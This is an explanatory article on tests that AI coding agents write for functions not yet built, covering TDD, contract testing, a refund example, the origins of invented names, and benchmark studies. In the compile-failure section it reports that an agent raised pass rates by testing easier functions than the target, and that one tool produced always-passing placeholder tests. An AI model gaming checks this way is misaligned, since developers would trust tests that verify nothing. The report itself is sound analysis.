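# Tests and interfaces that AI coding agents write for software that does not exist yet

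## What a test says about code that has not been written

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading and editing a project's files, running commands and using the results to decide its next steps. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the manual for the company's agent Claude Code, contrasts it with a chatbot that answers a question and then waits. Agents write many tests, which are short programs that run another program and check the outcome. Some of these tests use a function, web address or file that nobody has created. This may be a mistake, or it may be ordinary planning, since programmers have written tests before code for decades. The difference matters because other people or agents may later build whatever the test calls for.

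A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns an output. Python, the language of the example below, keeps functions in files called modules and groups modules in folders called packages. Code in one file can use a function from another after importing it by giving the module's path and the function's name. The interface of a piece of software is the part visible to the code that calls it: function names, inputs and the fields of a response. A contract is broader and covers everything that other software should be able to rely on, including errors and behaviour. An advance test is a test written before the thing it tests exists. A missing artifact is a function, endpoint (a web address where a service answers requests), file or package that the test relies on but that does not exist.

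### Tests that come before the code

The best-known way of working from tests to code is test-driven development (TDD). Kent Beck, who popularised it, describes five steps in *Canon TDD*. The programmer lists the situations the new behaviour should handle, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, refactors if needed (improves the code's structure without changing what it does), and repeats until the list is empty. Programmers call the inner loop "red, green, refactor", where red is a failing test and green a passing one. Simon Willison explains in *Red/green TDD* that a programmer who does not first watch the test fail may have written one that already passes and so checks nothing new.

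Beck separates the design of how a caller invokes a behaviour from the design of how the system carries it out. Writing the test settles mainly the first, through what Beck calls "primarily interface decisions", so under TDD somebody picks the function's name when writing the test. Ward Cunningham, another pioneer of the method, said that test-first coding "is not a testing technique". Janzen and Saiedian quote him in *Test Driven Development*, which also gives test-driven design as another name for the method.

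People did something similar well before Beck. Heilig, in *Day27*, quotes a 1957 textbook in which Daniel McCracken told programmers to work out a check case by hand before coding, so they could compare their answer with the machine's. According to *History of Iterative and Incremental Development*, NASA's Project Mercury team in the early 1960s worked in half-day rounds and wrote tests before each one. Beck, who speaks of a "rediscovery", wrote the testing tool SUnit in 1994 and showed test-driven development (TDD) to Cunningham in October 1995. McCracken's check case supplied only an expected result, the output that a test treats as correct (software researchers call its source the "oracle"), while a modern test written in advance also supplies names for the unwritten code. MOOC.fi's *What is TDD* cites a 2017 study in which only 12% of developers who claimed to practise TDD actually did.

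TDD usually happens inside one team, while a related practice, the consumer-driven contract, is used between teams. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) sets out the practice for companies whose programs call one another over a network. The consumer is the calling program and the provider is the service it calls. Each consumer's team writes down what it needs from the provider, ideally as checks that a machine can run. The provider's contract becomes the sum of those needs, so provider contracts "emerge to meet consumer expectations and demands".

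According to Robinson, one consumer's expectations have no authority over the whole service, because other consumers have their own. A consumer's expectations become a contract only when the provider accepts them, though Robinson expected providers to accept reasonable ones. Robinson thought the pattern suited a single company or a closed group of known services, where the provider has some say in how consumers set up contracts with it, and warned that demands unrelated to a service's proper business could make its design less coherent.

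The training workshop for Pact, a widely used tool for such contracts, starts before the provider exists. The consumer, a product-catalogue website, requests a list of products at `/products`. Its team guesses that the details of one product will be at `/products/{id}`, as is conventional on the web. The team's first tests pass, but only against a mock, a stand-in that returns whatever answers the team typed in. Once the provider is available, the list works, but every click through to a single product ends in a "not found" error because the provider's developers chose `/product/{id}`, in the singular. Pact reveals the mismatch when it replays the consumer's expectations against the real service, which returns status code 404 where the contract specifies 200, for success. The consumer's team then changes its path.

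Coding agents now receive instructions to work in the same order, tests before code. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, an earlier guide to the agent, recommends asking for tests first, including for functions the project does not yet have, then having the agent confirm that they fail, saving them to the project's history, and only then asking for code that passes them. Prime Radiant's *Superpowers*, a set of instructions that people can install in about a dozen agents, has the agent delete any code it wrote before the test. More than 271,000 GitHub users have starred it. Nous Research's *Test Driven Development*, which the Hermes agent loads as its working instructions, advises an agent that does not know how to test something to "Write the wished-for API" (that is, the interface). An agent that follows this advice is working correctly when it names a function that does not exist.

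Anthropic's version differs from Beck's in that the agent writes a group of tests and saves them together. Beck lists this as a mistake because making the first test pass often leads the programmer to change a decision that the other tests depend on. A human programmer then has to redo some work, but an agent told not to change the saved tests will build the interface as first imagined unless someone steps in.

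### A refund function that nobody wrote

Consider an invented case. An online shop's software has a package named `billing`. A developer asks an agent to add partial refunds, and the agent begins with this test:

```python
from billing.refunds import issue_partial_refund

def test_partial_refund_starts_as_pending():
    result = issue_partial_refund("ORD-1042", 1500)
    assert result["status"] == "pending"
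```

The first line of the test imports the function `issue_partial_refund` from the `refunds` module of the `billing` package. The fourth line calls it with an order number and an amount and stores the result. The last line fails the test unless the result's "status" field is "pending". The `billing` package has no `refunds` module yet, and no function with that name exists anywhere in the project, but in five lines the agent has made at least seven decisions about them.

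| Decision | In the test | A choice that might have served as well |
|---|---|---|
| Module path | `billing.refunds` | `payments.refunds`, or an existing file such as `billing.orders` |
| Function name | `issue_partial_refund` | `create_refund`, for full and partial refunds alike |
| Argument order | order number, then amount | the reverse, or each input labelled by name |
| Units | `1500`, with no currency | `15.00`, or an amount that carries its currency |
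| Return shape | a dictionary, i.e. a set of labelled values | a refund object, or just a refund number |
| Field name | `status` | `state` |
| Value | `"pending"` | `"processing"`, or `"completed"` |

The test constrains the eventual programmer more on some of these decisions than on others. It fails if the path, either of the two names or the value is changed in the code alone. Argument order is less constrained. A function that expects the amount first would receive the two inputs in the wrong order, but it might still pass because the test checks only the status. The test barely constrains the units. A programmer could treat 1500 as cents, which makes fifteen dollars, or as fifteen hundred dollars. Both versions of the function could return "pending", although one would refund a hundred times too much.

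The value "pending" is arguably the most important choice in the table, because it commits the shop to refunds that do not complete at once and that a bank or a member of staff has to finish later. The developer who asked for partial refunds may never have thought about this business rule. The test does not cover a refund larger than the order, a second refund on the same order, or an order number that does not exist. It fits Robinson's description of consumer contracts as "open and incomplete" well.

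### What the test runner reports

A test runner is a program that finds tests, runs them and lists the results. The usual one for Python is pytest. It begins by collecting, which means opening each test file and carrying out its import lines, and with the refund test it gets no further than the first line. The report looks roughly like this:

```
ERROR collecting tests/test_refunds.py
ImportError while importing test module 'tests/test_refunds.py'
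E   ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'billing.refunds'
Interrupted: 1 error during collection
```

The output does not include the word "failed" because no test has run. The runner's exit code, a number that other programs can read, also distinguishes this case from a test failure. pytest's *Exit codes* reserves code 1 for runs in which tests ran and some failed, and code 2 for interrupted runs. rstest's *Exit codes*, the documentation for a tool that borrows pytest's numbering, adds that an error during collection counts as an interruption.

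Suppose a developer now fills the gap a little at a time, running the test after each change.

1. With no module, the report is the one above: `ModuleNotFoundError`, exit code 2.
2. The developer creates an empty file, `billing/refunds.py`. Python finds the module but not the function, and the message becomes "cannot import name 'issue_partial_refund'". Python's *Built-in Exceptions* assigns this to the more general `ImportError`. The exit code is still 2.
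3. The developer adds a function with the right name that does nothing. The test runs for the first time. The function hands back Python's empty value, which has no "status" to look up, so the test crashes and pytest counts one failure, exit code 1.
4. The function returns a status of "completed". The assertion itself now fails, and pytest prints the two values side by side.
5. The function returns "pending", typed in as a fixed answer. The test passes with exit code 0, and no money has moved.

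Missing behaviour causes the failure only from the third stage on, and the fourth shows this most clearly. At the first two stages, the test report would have been the same if the agent had written "purple" instead of "pending". The fifth stage is a legitimate temporary step in TDD. Nous Research's instructions allow hard-coded answers at the green step, to be corrected afterwards, but a project that stops there still can't issue refunds even though its test passes.

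Practitioners disagree about whether the first stage counts as red. MOOC.fi teaches that a crash or a compile error (code that the machine cannot translate into a program) counts as a failing test. According to Patel's notes, so does Beck's 2002 book *Test-Driven Development By Example*, where the red test "perhaps doesn't even compile at first". Nous Research is stricter and has its agent fix errors and rerun the test until it fails because the feature is missing. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 records on TDD and language models in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*. For tests that reproduce a reported bug, they also treat a test that will not compile, a fault in the environment and a failure that exposes the bug as different outcomes.

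The dispute hardly matters to a programmer working alone, who knows the function is missing because she was about to write it, and who reaches the fourth stage within minutes. It matters more to someone who receives the test from an agent, because an unresolved import has several possible causes. TechOverflow's *How to fix pytest E ModuleNotFoundError* (2024) describes a case where the message was "No module named 'MyModule'" even though the module existed. Adding an empty file named `__init__.py` to the test folder fixed the error. In the shop's case, the project might already handle refunds in `billing/refund.py`, without the final s. The runner would print the same message as if there were no refund code at all, and a developer who responded by creating `billing/refunds.py` would leave the shop with two refund systems. Even when the import works, the test itself may be wrong. In *Benchmarking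 LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), calls that misused a project's existing interfaces were among the main reasons agents' tests failed.

A quick way to learn more is to skip to the third or fourth stage by adding an empty function, or one that returns a wrong answer, and running the test again. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the red step is there to prove that the test can detect absent behaviour. If the failure moves to the assertion, it proves this, but it does not prove that anyone wanted the function.

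### A report or a demand

When a test fails, the runner cannot determine whether the test or the project is wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the same difficulty in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, so the two lists may match word for word. If the man comes home with margarine when his list has butter, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*), and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective's list has butter when the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the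 basket.

This section applies Anscombe's example to tests, though she was not writing about software. The refund test can be a report that `billing.refunds` contains a function with a certain name and behavior. As a report it is false, and the remedy is to correct or delete it. The test can also be a demand that the project contain such a function, in which case it is unmet rather than false, and the remedy is to write the function. The five lines of code and the error message are the same in both cases.

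In Pact's workshop, one test fails because the consumer's expectation is wrong, and another fails because the provider lacks a feature. In the first case, the consumer's team assumes the path `/products/{id}` for a service that another team is building. The path is wrong, so the consumer's team changes its own code. Some steps later, the teams agree that callers must present a password-like token. The consumer's developers add a test that expects code 401, for "unauthorised", when a request has no token. The provider does not check for tokens yet, so it returns 200. This failure looks just like the earlier one, with an expected code beside a different actual code, but this time the provider's code has to change. Microsoft's *Consumer-driven Contract Testing (CDC)* lists the same two causes for a failed check, a wrong expectation in the consumer or something missing or broken in the provider.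 It also advises the teams to talk, since contracts do not replace discussion.

In the workshop's second case, the test for code 401 was a demand because people had discussed it and agreed on it beforehand. Similarly, Anscombe's list serves as an order because the man's wife gave it to him. A test that an agent writes in advance may have no such agreement or instruction behind it. If a developer told the agent to work test-first and then approved the test, the developer has adopted it as a demand. If nobody has read the test, it is at most a proposal, and failing it is not a fault in the project.

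A single test can also describe existing code and specify code that has not been written. The refund test relies on a `billing` package, which exists, and a `refunds` module, which does not. The agent may have looked at the package and made up the module on purpose, in which case the import line correctly describes the package and specifies a module that still has to be written.

Anscombe's distinction concerns the role a shopping list plays, so we can apply it to a test without first deciding whether language models have beliefs or desires. Later philosophers, starting with John Searle in 1975, used her example to develop a theory of beliefs and desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her passage mentions neither.

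### Three readings of the refund test

A developer who comes across the refund test in a project, with no note to explain it, could take it in three ways.

When a test imports a module that does not exist, the import could be a hallucination, meaning that the agent presented the module as real by writing the import as if the module were already there. An agent that announces a failing test for a function it is about to write is not hallucinating, because it has not presented the function as real.

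The agent may have inferred the name from the project's conventions, for example if other modules have plural names and other functions begin with `issue_`. Such a guess can be good even though no code matches it yet, but a reasonable guess can also be wrong, as the Pact team's was with `/products/{id}`.

Or the test could be steering, meaning that it shapes what gets built, even if the agent had no plan to do so. The next person or agent who tries to make it pass will create `billing.refunds` and not `payments.refunds`, return a field named "status", and have refunds start as pending. Other code will then depend on those choices.

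The first two readings are competing explanations of where the name came from. Steering concerns what happens afterwards, so it is compatible with either. A name that an agent made up by mistake steers a project as effectively as a well-chosen one if somebody writes code to match it.

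## Why an agent names something that is not there: error, memory or convention

A developer who finds the nonexistent module `billing.refunds` in an agent's test cannot tell from the name why the agent used it. The agent may have made a mistake, remembered a module from other code, or inferred what this project's developers would probably choose. The name looks the same in each case because a language model produces it by the same process.

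A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on patterns the model learned in training from a vast amount of existing code, and on the context, which is all the text so far, including the developer's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run.

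Suppose the agent has written `from billing.` and needs the next token. If it has listed the folder, the names of the real modules are in its context and become likely. If the request is about refunds, `refunds` is likely too, whether or not the file exists, because many Python projects name their modules this way. Predicting the token does not involve looking at the disk. To check, the agent has to run a separate command that lists the folder, and it may not do so. Once the agent has written `refunds`, that name influences the tokens that follow. A function with "refund" in its name becomes likely, then a call to that function, and one early guess leads to a complete and consistent interface.

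### Where the name comes from

An agent told to write tests first has to name things that do not exist. *TDD-Agent* (2026), for example, has the agent read the project with search tools and write unit tests for a target function before anyone implements it. Such an instruction explains why a test names something missing, but not why the agent chose that particular name.

The instruction also makes import errors less useful for catching wrong names. An agent that expects its test to pass will usually treat `ModuleNotFoundError` as a mistake and look for the right path, but an agent that expects a failure can take the error as the failure it was waiting for. To guard against this, the test-first prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to confirm that a test fails "for the right reason, not an unrelated import or fixture error" (a fixture is code that sets up what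 a test needs). That works well for a bug in existing code, but when the module is new, the import error is related to the missing feature. The agent then has to judge whether `billing.refunds` is missing because nobody has built it or because the real module is `billing.refund`.

Agents also use names that don't exist when they haven't read the code that defines the real ones. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write tests for individual functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. The models saw only the function and the name and outline of the class around it. Invented or misused interfaces were the most common kind of failure in every language except Go, accounting for 48% of all attempts in Rust and 36% in PHP. Without the rest of the project, a model has to guess constructors, helper functions and import paths from what similar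 projects usually contain.

Showing the models the whole file reduced the share of attempts that failed in this way from 48% to 36% in Rust and from 19% to 14% in Go. The share barely changed in Ruby, rose slightly in Julia, and rose from 36% to 41% in PHP. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that in PHP the extra code gave models more framework functions to misuse. Lack of context is therefore one cause but not the only one, since models can still write a wrong name when they have the right file.

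Models also blend real names. Suppose the shop's code contains `cancel_order` and `reverse_payment`. In a test about payments, a model that has just written `cancel_` may well continue with `payment`, and `cancel_payment` looks as natural as either original. Models also mix whole calls. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examines how models respond when the prompt documents a library change that conflicts with their training. Among answers that did not adopt the change at all, 16.4% used the old interface and 12.3% mixed old and new calls. When the documented name was unfamiliar, models often replaced it with an invented one.

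A name can also be real but belong to another version of the library. Libraries add, rename and remove functions between releases, and a model's training data contains code written for many releases, often with no indication of which. The model may then call a function that the installed version no longer has or does not have yet. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a benchmark of 116 Python problems, each tied to a particular library version, of which GPT-4o solved only 39.9% even with ten attempts at each. A developer can fix this kind of error by changing the call or installing another version of the library. Writing the function from scratch would duplicate something that already exists.

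Finally, an agent can infer a name from convention. If the shop's other functions begin with `issue_`, the model can write `issue_partial_refund` without remembering it. The convention may come from the whole field rather than the project, as with the Pact team's `/products/{id}`.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) offers a scale for judging how much convention determines such details. A detail scores 0 if the task description states it, 1 if the agent can find it in the project, 2 if convention constrains it, and 3 if the original programmer chose it freely. In the study, the model GPT 5.6 Luna scored details that appeared in both the hidden tests and the original programmers' solutions for a set of real programming tasks. File paths averaged 1.19, names 1.88 and signatures 2.45. These scores are a model's judgments, and an average can hide a mixture of easy and impossible cases, but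 they suggest that convention is a better guide to a function's name than to its signature. In the refund test, the order and units of the inputs would then be the riskiest guesses, and the test barely checks either.

### How often generated tests fail to compile

Because the Java compiler rejects any name it cannot find, two 2026 studies of Java tests give some idea of how often models get names wrong by accident. The code under test already existed in both studies, so none of the missing names referred to code planned for later.

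In *BreakGuard*, Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) set out to generate tests that would warn developers when a new version of a library breaks their program. They took 89 real library updates that had caused failures across 31 projects, and found 5,790 methods that called those libraries. For each method they asked a model for one test file, using three models and three amounts of context, from bare method signatures to the source code of the whole class. Each model had one attempt per file and never saw the compiler's output. The researchers banned mocks because a stand-in for the library could not reveal a change in it, so the tests had to construct real objects.

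In the best set-up, Qwen3-Coder with the whole class, only 33.5% of the files compiled. Raj and colleagues sorted the 3,851 failures and found that undefined symbols, such as unknown classes or methods, accounted for 62% and undefined packages for another 22%. Not all of these errors involved invented names. A test that uses a real class without importing it also produces an undefined symbol, and the researchers mention missing imports and wrong dependencies alongside invented references.

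*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looked for kinds of behaviour that generated tests regularly leave unchecked. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of these tests, 1,437 (10.0%) failed to compile. Unresolved symbols caused only 432 of those failures, slightly fewer than the 446 caused by tests that tried to access private parts of the code.

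| | Raj and colleagues, best set-up | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,790 files | 14,320 |
| Code under test | Methods inside real projects | Functions packaged to run on their own |
| Models | Qwen3-Coder (480B) | GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Repair after an error | None | One round, under one of the four prompting methods |
| Failed to compile | 66.5% | 10.0% |
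| Failed because of a name not found | About 56% | 3.0% |

The last row is calculated from the others. BreakGuard's figure is 84% of 66.5%, or about 56%, and the other is 432 of 14,320, or 3.0%. The overall failure rates differ by a factor of about seven, but the rates for missing names differ by a factor of about eighteen.

The tasks explain much of this. Shi and colleagues packaged each function as a small project and accepted it only after it had compiled and run. The model received the function's source code, and a test needed little else. A BreakGuard test had to work inside a real project, which gave the model more names to get wrong. Creating one object there may require three others, each defined in a file the model had not seen.

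The two studies also used different models. GPT-4o, one of the models Raj and colleagues used, has training data that ends in October 2023, while Shi and colleagues used newer models. But a model's date and size do not fully explain the gap, because results varied widely within each study. In BreakGuard, 96.3% of GPT-OSS's files failed to compile when it was given the whole class, against 67.7% of GPT-4o's. In the blind-spot study, 65.3% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's tests were excluded for failures of all kinds, against 13.4% of GPT-5.4's. Context also mattered, since GPT-4o's compile failures in BreakGuard rose to 82.5% when it was given only signatures. The two studies share no model or task, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each factor explains.

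The 10.0% also slightly understates how often the generated tests failed to compile, because it includes Panta, an existing tool with a repair step that was one of the four prompting methods. Shi and colleagues recorded no compile failures for Panta, but 1,073 of its 3,580 outputs were placeholders that always pass and check nothing. They excluded the placeholders from their later analysis but counted them in the total of 14,320. The other three methods had a combined compile failure rate of about 13%.

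Neither figure is a good estimate for a coding agent in practice, because the agent can run the compiler, read the error and try again. Le Quang and colleagues tested this on a smaller sample by giving the agent Claude Code full access to each project. The pass rate rose from 43% to 98% in Go and from 39% to 72% in Rust. In PHP it rose from 48% to 60%, but the share of tests that directly called the function they were meant to test fell from 99% to 28%, because the agent switched to functions that were easier to call. An agent that can see its errors will remove many of the names it invented by mistake, but sometimes it does this by testing a different function.

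### Names that hidden tests require

Compile failures measure error but reveal little about memory or convention. The best-documented evidence on memory and convention comes from a benchmark in which people wrote the tests and models had to satisfy them without seeing them. It therefore shows how models cope with names they haven't been told, but not how agents choose names for their own tests.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and writes its own solution. The benchmark tests that solution with tests from the original pull request, which the model has never seen. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removing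 those that looked unfair.

In February 2026 the company reported that many unfair tasks had survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

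- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the solution that the issue did not state, so they rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra functionality that the issue did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The auditors chose these 138 tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the auditors did not check the other 362.

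One of the tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer added while making the change but which does not appear in the issue. If a model makes pyreverse read type hints correctly without defining a function of that name, the test file will still stop at its import line with "cannot import name". The same error occurs in the second stage of the refund example, where the module exists but the function does not, except that here the feature may be finished and working.

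OpenAI allows that some models might infer the name `get_annotation`. It follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, which the test imports on the same line, and "annotation" is Python's usual word for a type hint. On the four-point scale this might be a 2. But convention only makes the name plausible, and `get_type_hint` would have been plausible too.

A task from Django, a popular framework for building websites, provides an example of an agent using a name from memory. The task's hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task, one of 31 it solved that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning mentioned an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was working on might be older than that. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. The model had apparently learned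 about it from release notes or similar text and then added it to a version of Django that did not have it yet.

When GPT-5.2 wrote `edit_only`, its copy of the project had no parameter with that name. Someone who searched only that copy would have concluded that the model invented the name. Without the written reasoning, the name might also have looked like a good inference, because it describes what the parameter does.

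To see how common such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file and function that a fix had changed, and recalled word for word the comment above the changed lines. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

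*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a benchmark with an optional "interface" field that lists any new public functions or classes the tests will use, so that a good solution does not fail because of a class name or module path. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* still estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, with overly strict tests again among the main problems, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because tests required exact class names. It concludes that these tasks tested whether a model could guess what the maintainers had in mind or had memorised the tasks. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presented a new edition with 480 of the tasks repaired or retired, and the leading systems now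 solve almost all of it.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* includes an experiment on telling models the names, using 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the tests and the original solution share new names. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 55.9% of the tasks without hints, 54.4% with the names alone, and 73.5% when also given each item's kind, location and signature. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a weaker model, solved 10.3%, 22.1% and 29.4% in the same three conditions. Each model had only one run per task, so small differences mean little. But the pattern fits the judge's scores, since the stronger model gained nothing from names that it could often guess, find or remember, and a good deal from details such as the order of the inputs.

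### How often two agents would agree

Unstated names add up quickly. Suppose that one agent writes the refund test and another writes the refund code without seeing it. Both choose the function's name independently from the same three candidates, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They agree if both choose the first, both choose the second or both choose the third:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

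The two agents agree on such a choice 54% of the time, although each has a clear favourite. The refund test depends on five of these choices: the module path, the function name, the shape of the returned result, the field name and the value "pending". If the odds are the same for each and the choices are independent, the agents would agree on all five with probability 0.54⁵, or about 4.6%. The test would fail the other 95% of the time, even if the second agent's code refunds customers correctly.

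Strong conventions make agreement much more likely. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the agents agree on one choice about 90% of the time and on all five about 60% of the time. Real choices are not fully independent. An agent that settles on one style of interface tends to keep to it, which makes complete agreement more likely than the multiplication suggests. Two agents that have opened different files may agree less often. If the second agent can read the test, it can copy the names instead of guessing them.

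The calculation also helps to recognise memory. Convention can reasonably explain why a model matches one or two of a programmer's unstated choices. But if it matches five that the programmer could easily have made differently, the model has more likely seen the code, or something derived from it, than guessed them all by luck.

### Telling the causes apart

The easiest evidence to get is often the record of the agent's session. If the agent listed the `billing` folder, found no refund module and then wrote the import, it knew the module was missing when it chose the name. If it never looked, the name may be a guess. Some agents also write out their reasoning, which OpenAI used to trace `edit_only`, though a model may leave things out. If the record does not show why the agent chose the name, a developer can experiment.

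| Origin of the name | Repeated runs | After renaming the project's functions | Other releases of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or blend | Often varies, though some slips recur | Hard to predict | Usually absent |
| Memory of another version | Mostly the same name | Stays the same | Present |
| The project's own habits | A few similar names | Follows the new habit | Does not apply |
| Habits of the whole field | A few similar names | Stays the same | May appear by coincidence |

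An agent may name something that does not exist because it never opened the relevant code. A developer can test for this by showing the agent the file and running the request again. If the agent then uses a name that exists, not having seen the file was probably the cause.

**Repeated sampling** means giving the same request to fresh sessions and counting the names that come back. The model must run at its ordinary settings, not at the "temperature" of zero used in many experiments, which makes it choose the most likely token nearly every time and hides the alternatives. Ten runs are enough to show whether a name is one of many or a clear favourite, but they give only a rough estimate of its probability. A name with a true probability of 0.74 would still appear ten times out of ten in about one experiment in twenty. A stable name may also be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake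 every time.

Published studies have tried versions of this check. *TestJack* (2026) compares different models instead of running one model repeatedly. It treats a requirement as ambiguous if the task description does not state it and most models that otherwise passed the task left it out. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks (25.7%) in the DeepSWE benchmark had incomplete descriptions. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) measures how much different models' invented package names overlap, and finds that temperature has little consistent effect on how often models invent them. Raj and colleagues generated each test only once, at temperature zero, and left repeated sampling to future work.

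Renaming a project's functions can show whether the agent follows that project's conventions. A developer could change the `issue_` prefix to `post_` throughout a copy of the shop's code and ask the agent for partial refunds again. If the new test calls `post_partial_refund`, the agent was following the project's convention. If it still calls `issue_partial_refund`, the name came from training, either as a memory or as a convention of the wider field.

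*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a renaming on SWE-bench Verified. The system replaced a project's own names consistently (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and translated the agent's commands back, so the software behaved as before. Renaming alone reduced the share of tasks solved by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points in the three models tested this way. Rewording the issues did not reduce the share for two of the models and reduced it by 2.0 points for the third. In one Django task, an agent working with the familiar names went almost straight to the right file and needed 37 actions. When all the paper's changes were applied, it needed 217 actions to reach the same fix.

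Chen and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar names simply make the work harder by applying their full set of changes to 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, which therefore could not have memorised them. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the changes, which suggests that familiarity explains the earlier losses. On the older benchmark, the same changes had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden a real effect. The study shows that familiar names matter to agents, but it does not directly test where an invented name comes from, because it counted solved tasks and not the names that agents gave to new functions.

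In a related test, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) asked models to name the file containing a bug from the text of the issue alone, without seeing the project. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that memory helped. Even on the outside projects, models could name the right file up to 53% of the time without opening any, whether by knowing the project or by guessing how programmers usually arrange their code.

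A developer can check a library name most directly by searching for it in the documentation and source code of versions before and after the installed one. A match in a later version suggests memory if the model's training data could have included that version, as with `edit_only`. If the version came out after the training data ended, the name cannot have come from memory of it. The library's maintainers may have chosen the same name by following the same conventions, or they may have added it because models kept using it in generated code.

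Tools already automate part of this search. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and a colleague, 2026) extracts the names from generated code and looks them up in a database built from a library's documentation. In a preliminary trial on changes to Android interfaces, it gave fewer false alarms than standard scores or a model acting as judge. Running the same lookup on several releases would distinguish names that belong to the wrong version from names that never existed.

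Checking whether a name exists cannot distinguish a planned name from a mistaken one. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts missing modules, functions and parameters as hallucinations because they conflict with existing libraries. A tool that applied this definition to a whole project would flag every test written for a module that does not exist yet. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic bug fixing, instead defines a hallucination as output that the available evidence does not support. Under that definition, a name is well supported if it follows the project's naming conventions and answers a request for a new feature, even though it does not exist yet.

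Asking the agent whether something exists is the easiest check, but the least reliable if the agent answers from memory. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models described a nonexistent package as if it were real when asked for help with it. That benchmark tests requests that assume the thing exists, not neutral questions about a name the agent has just written. A developer can avoid the assumption by asking a fresh session, "Does this project contain a function that issues partial refunds, and if so, where?", and requiring a file and line number. The agent then has to search the project to answer, and the developer can open the file to check.

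## How well agents specify behaviour before the code exists

Suppose the shop's team has checked that no refund code exists and is happy with the name `billing.refunds`. Before anyone writes the function, the team needs to know whether the agent's test describes the right behaviour. The test could require something wrong, such as a status of "completed" even though the bank takes two days to pay. It could also require too little, so that badly broken code passes. Running the test against a correct version of the code exposes most wrong requirements, because the code fails them, but it doesn't expose missing ones, because correct code passes even a test that checks nothing.

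### Counting the faults a test catches

Researchers use mutation testing to measure how strict a test is. They make many copies of a correct program, each with one small deliberate fault. These copies are called mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test kills.

Suppose a developer has now written the refund function correctly, with amounts in cents:

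```python
def issue_partial_refund(order_number, cents):
    order = find_order(order_number)
    if cents > order["refundable"]:
        raise ValueError("more than the remaining balance")
    order["refundable"] -= cents
    return {"status": "pending"}
```

Order ORD-1042 has 4000 cents left to refund. The original test refunds 1500 cents and checks that the status is "pending". A second test, starting from the same balance, refunds all 4000 cents, then tries to refund one more cent and checks that this raises a `ValueError`.

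| Change to the code | Effect | Original test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | The shop refuses to refund the whole balance | Passes | Fails |
| `-=` becomes `+=` | Every refund increases the balance | Passes | Fails |
| `"pending"` becomes `""` | The status is blank | Fails | Passes |

The original test kills one mutant out of three, and the two tests together kill all three. The original test runs four of the five lines in the function's body, so its line coverage is 80%. It runs the line that reduces the balance but never checks the balance afterwards.

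### Requirements without the code

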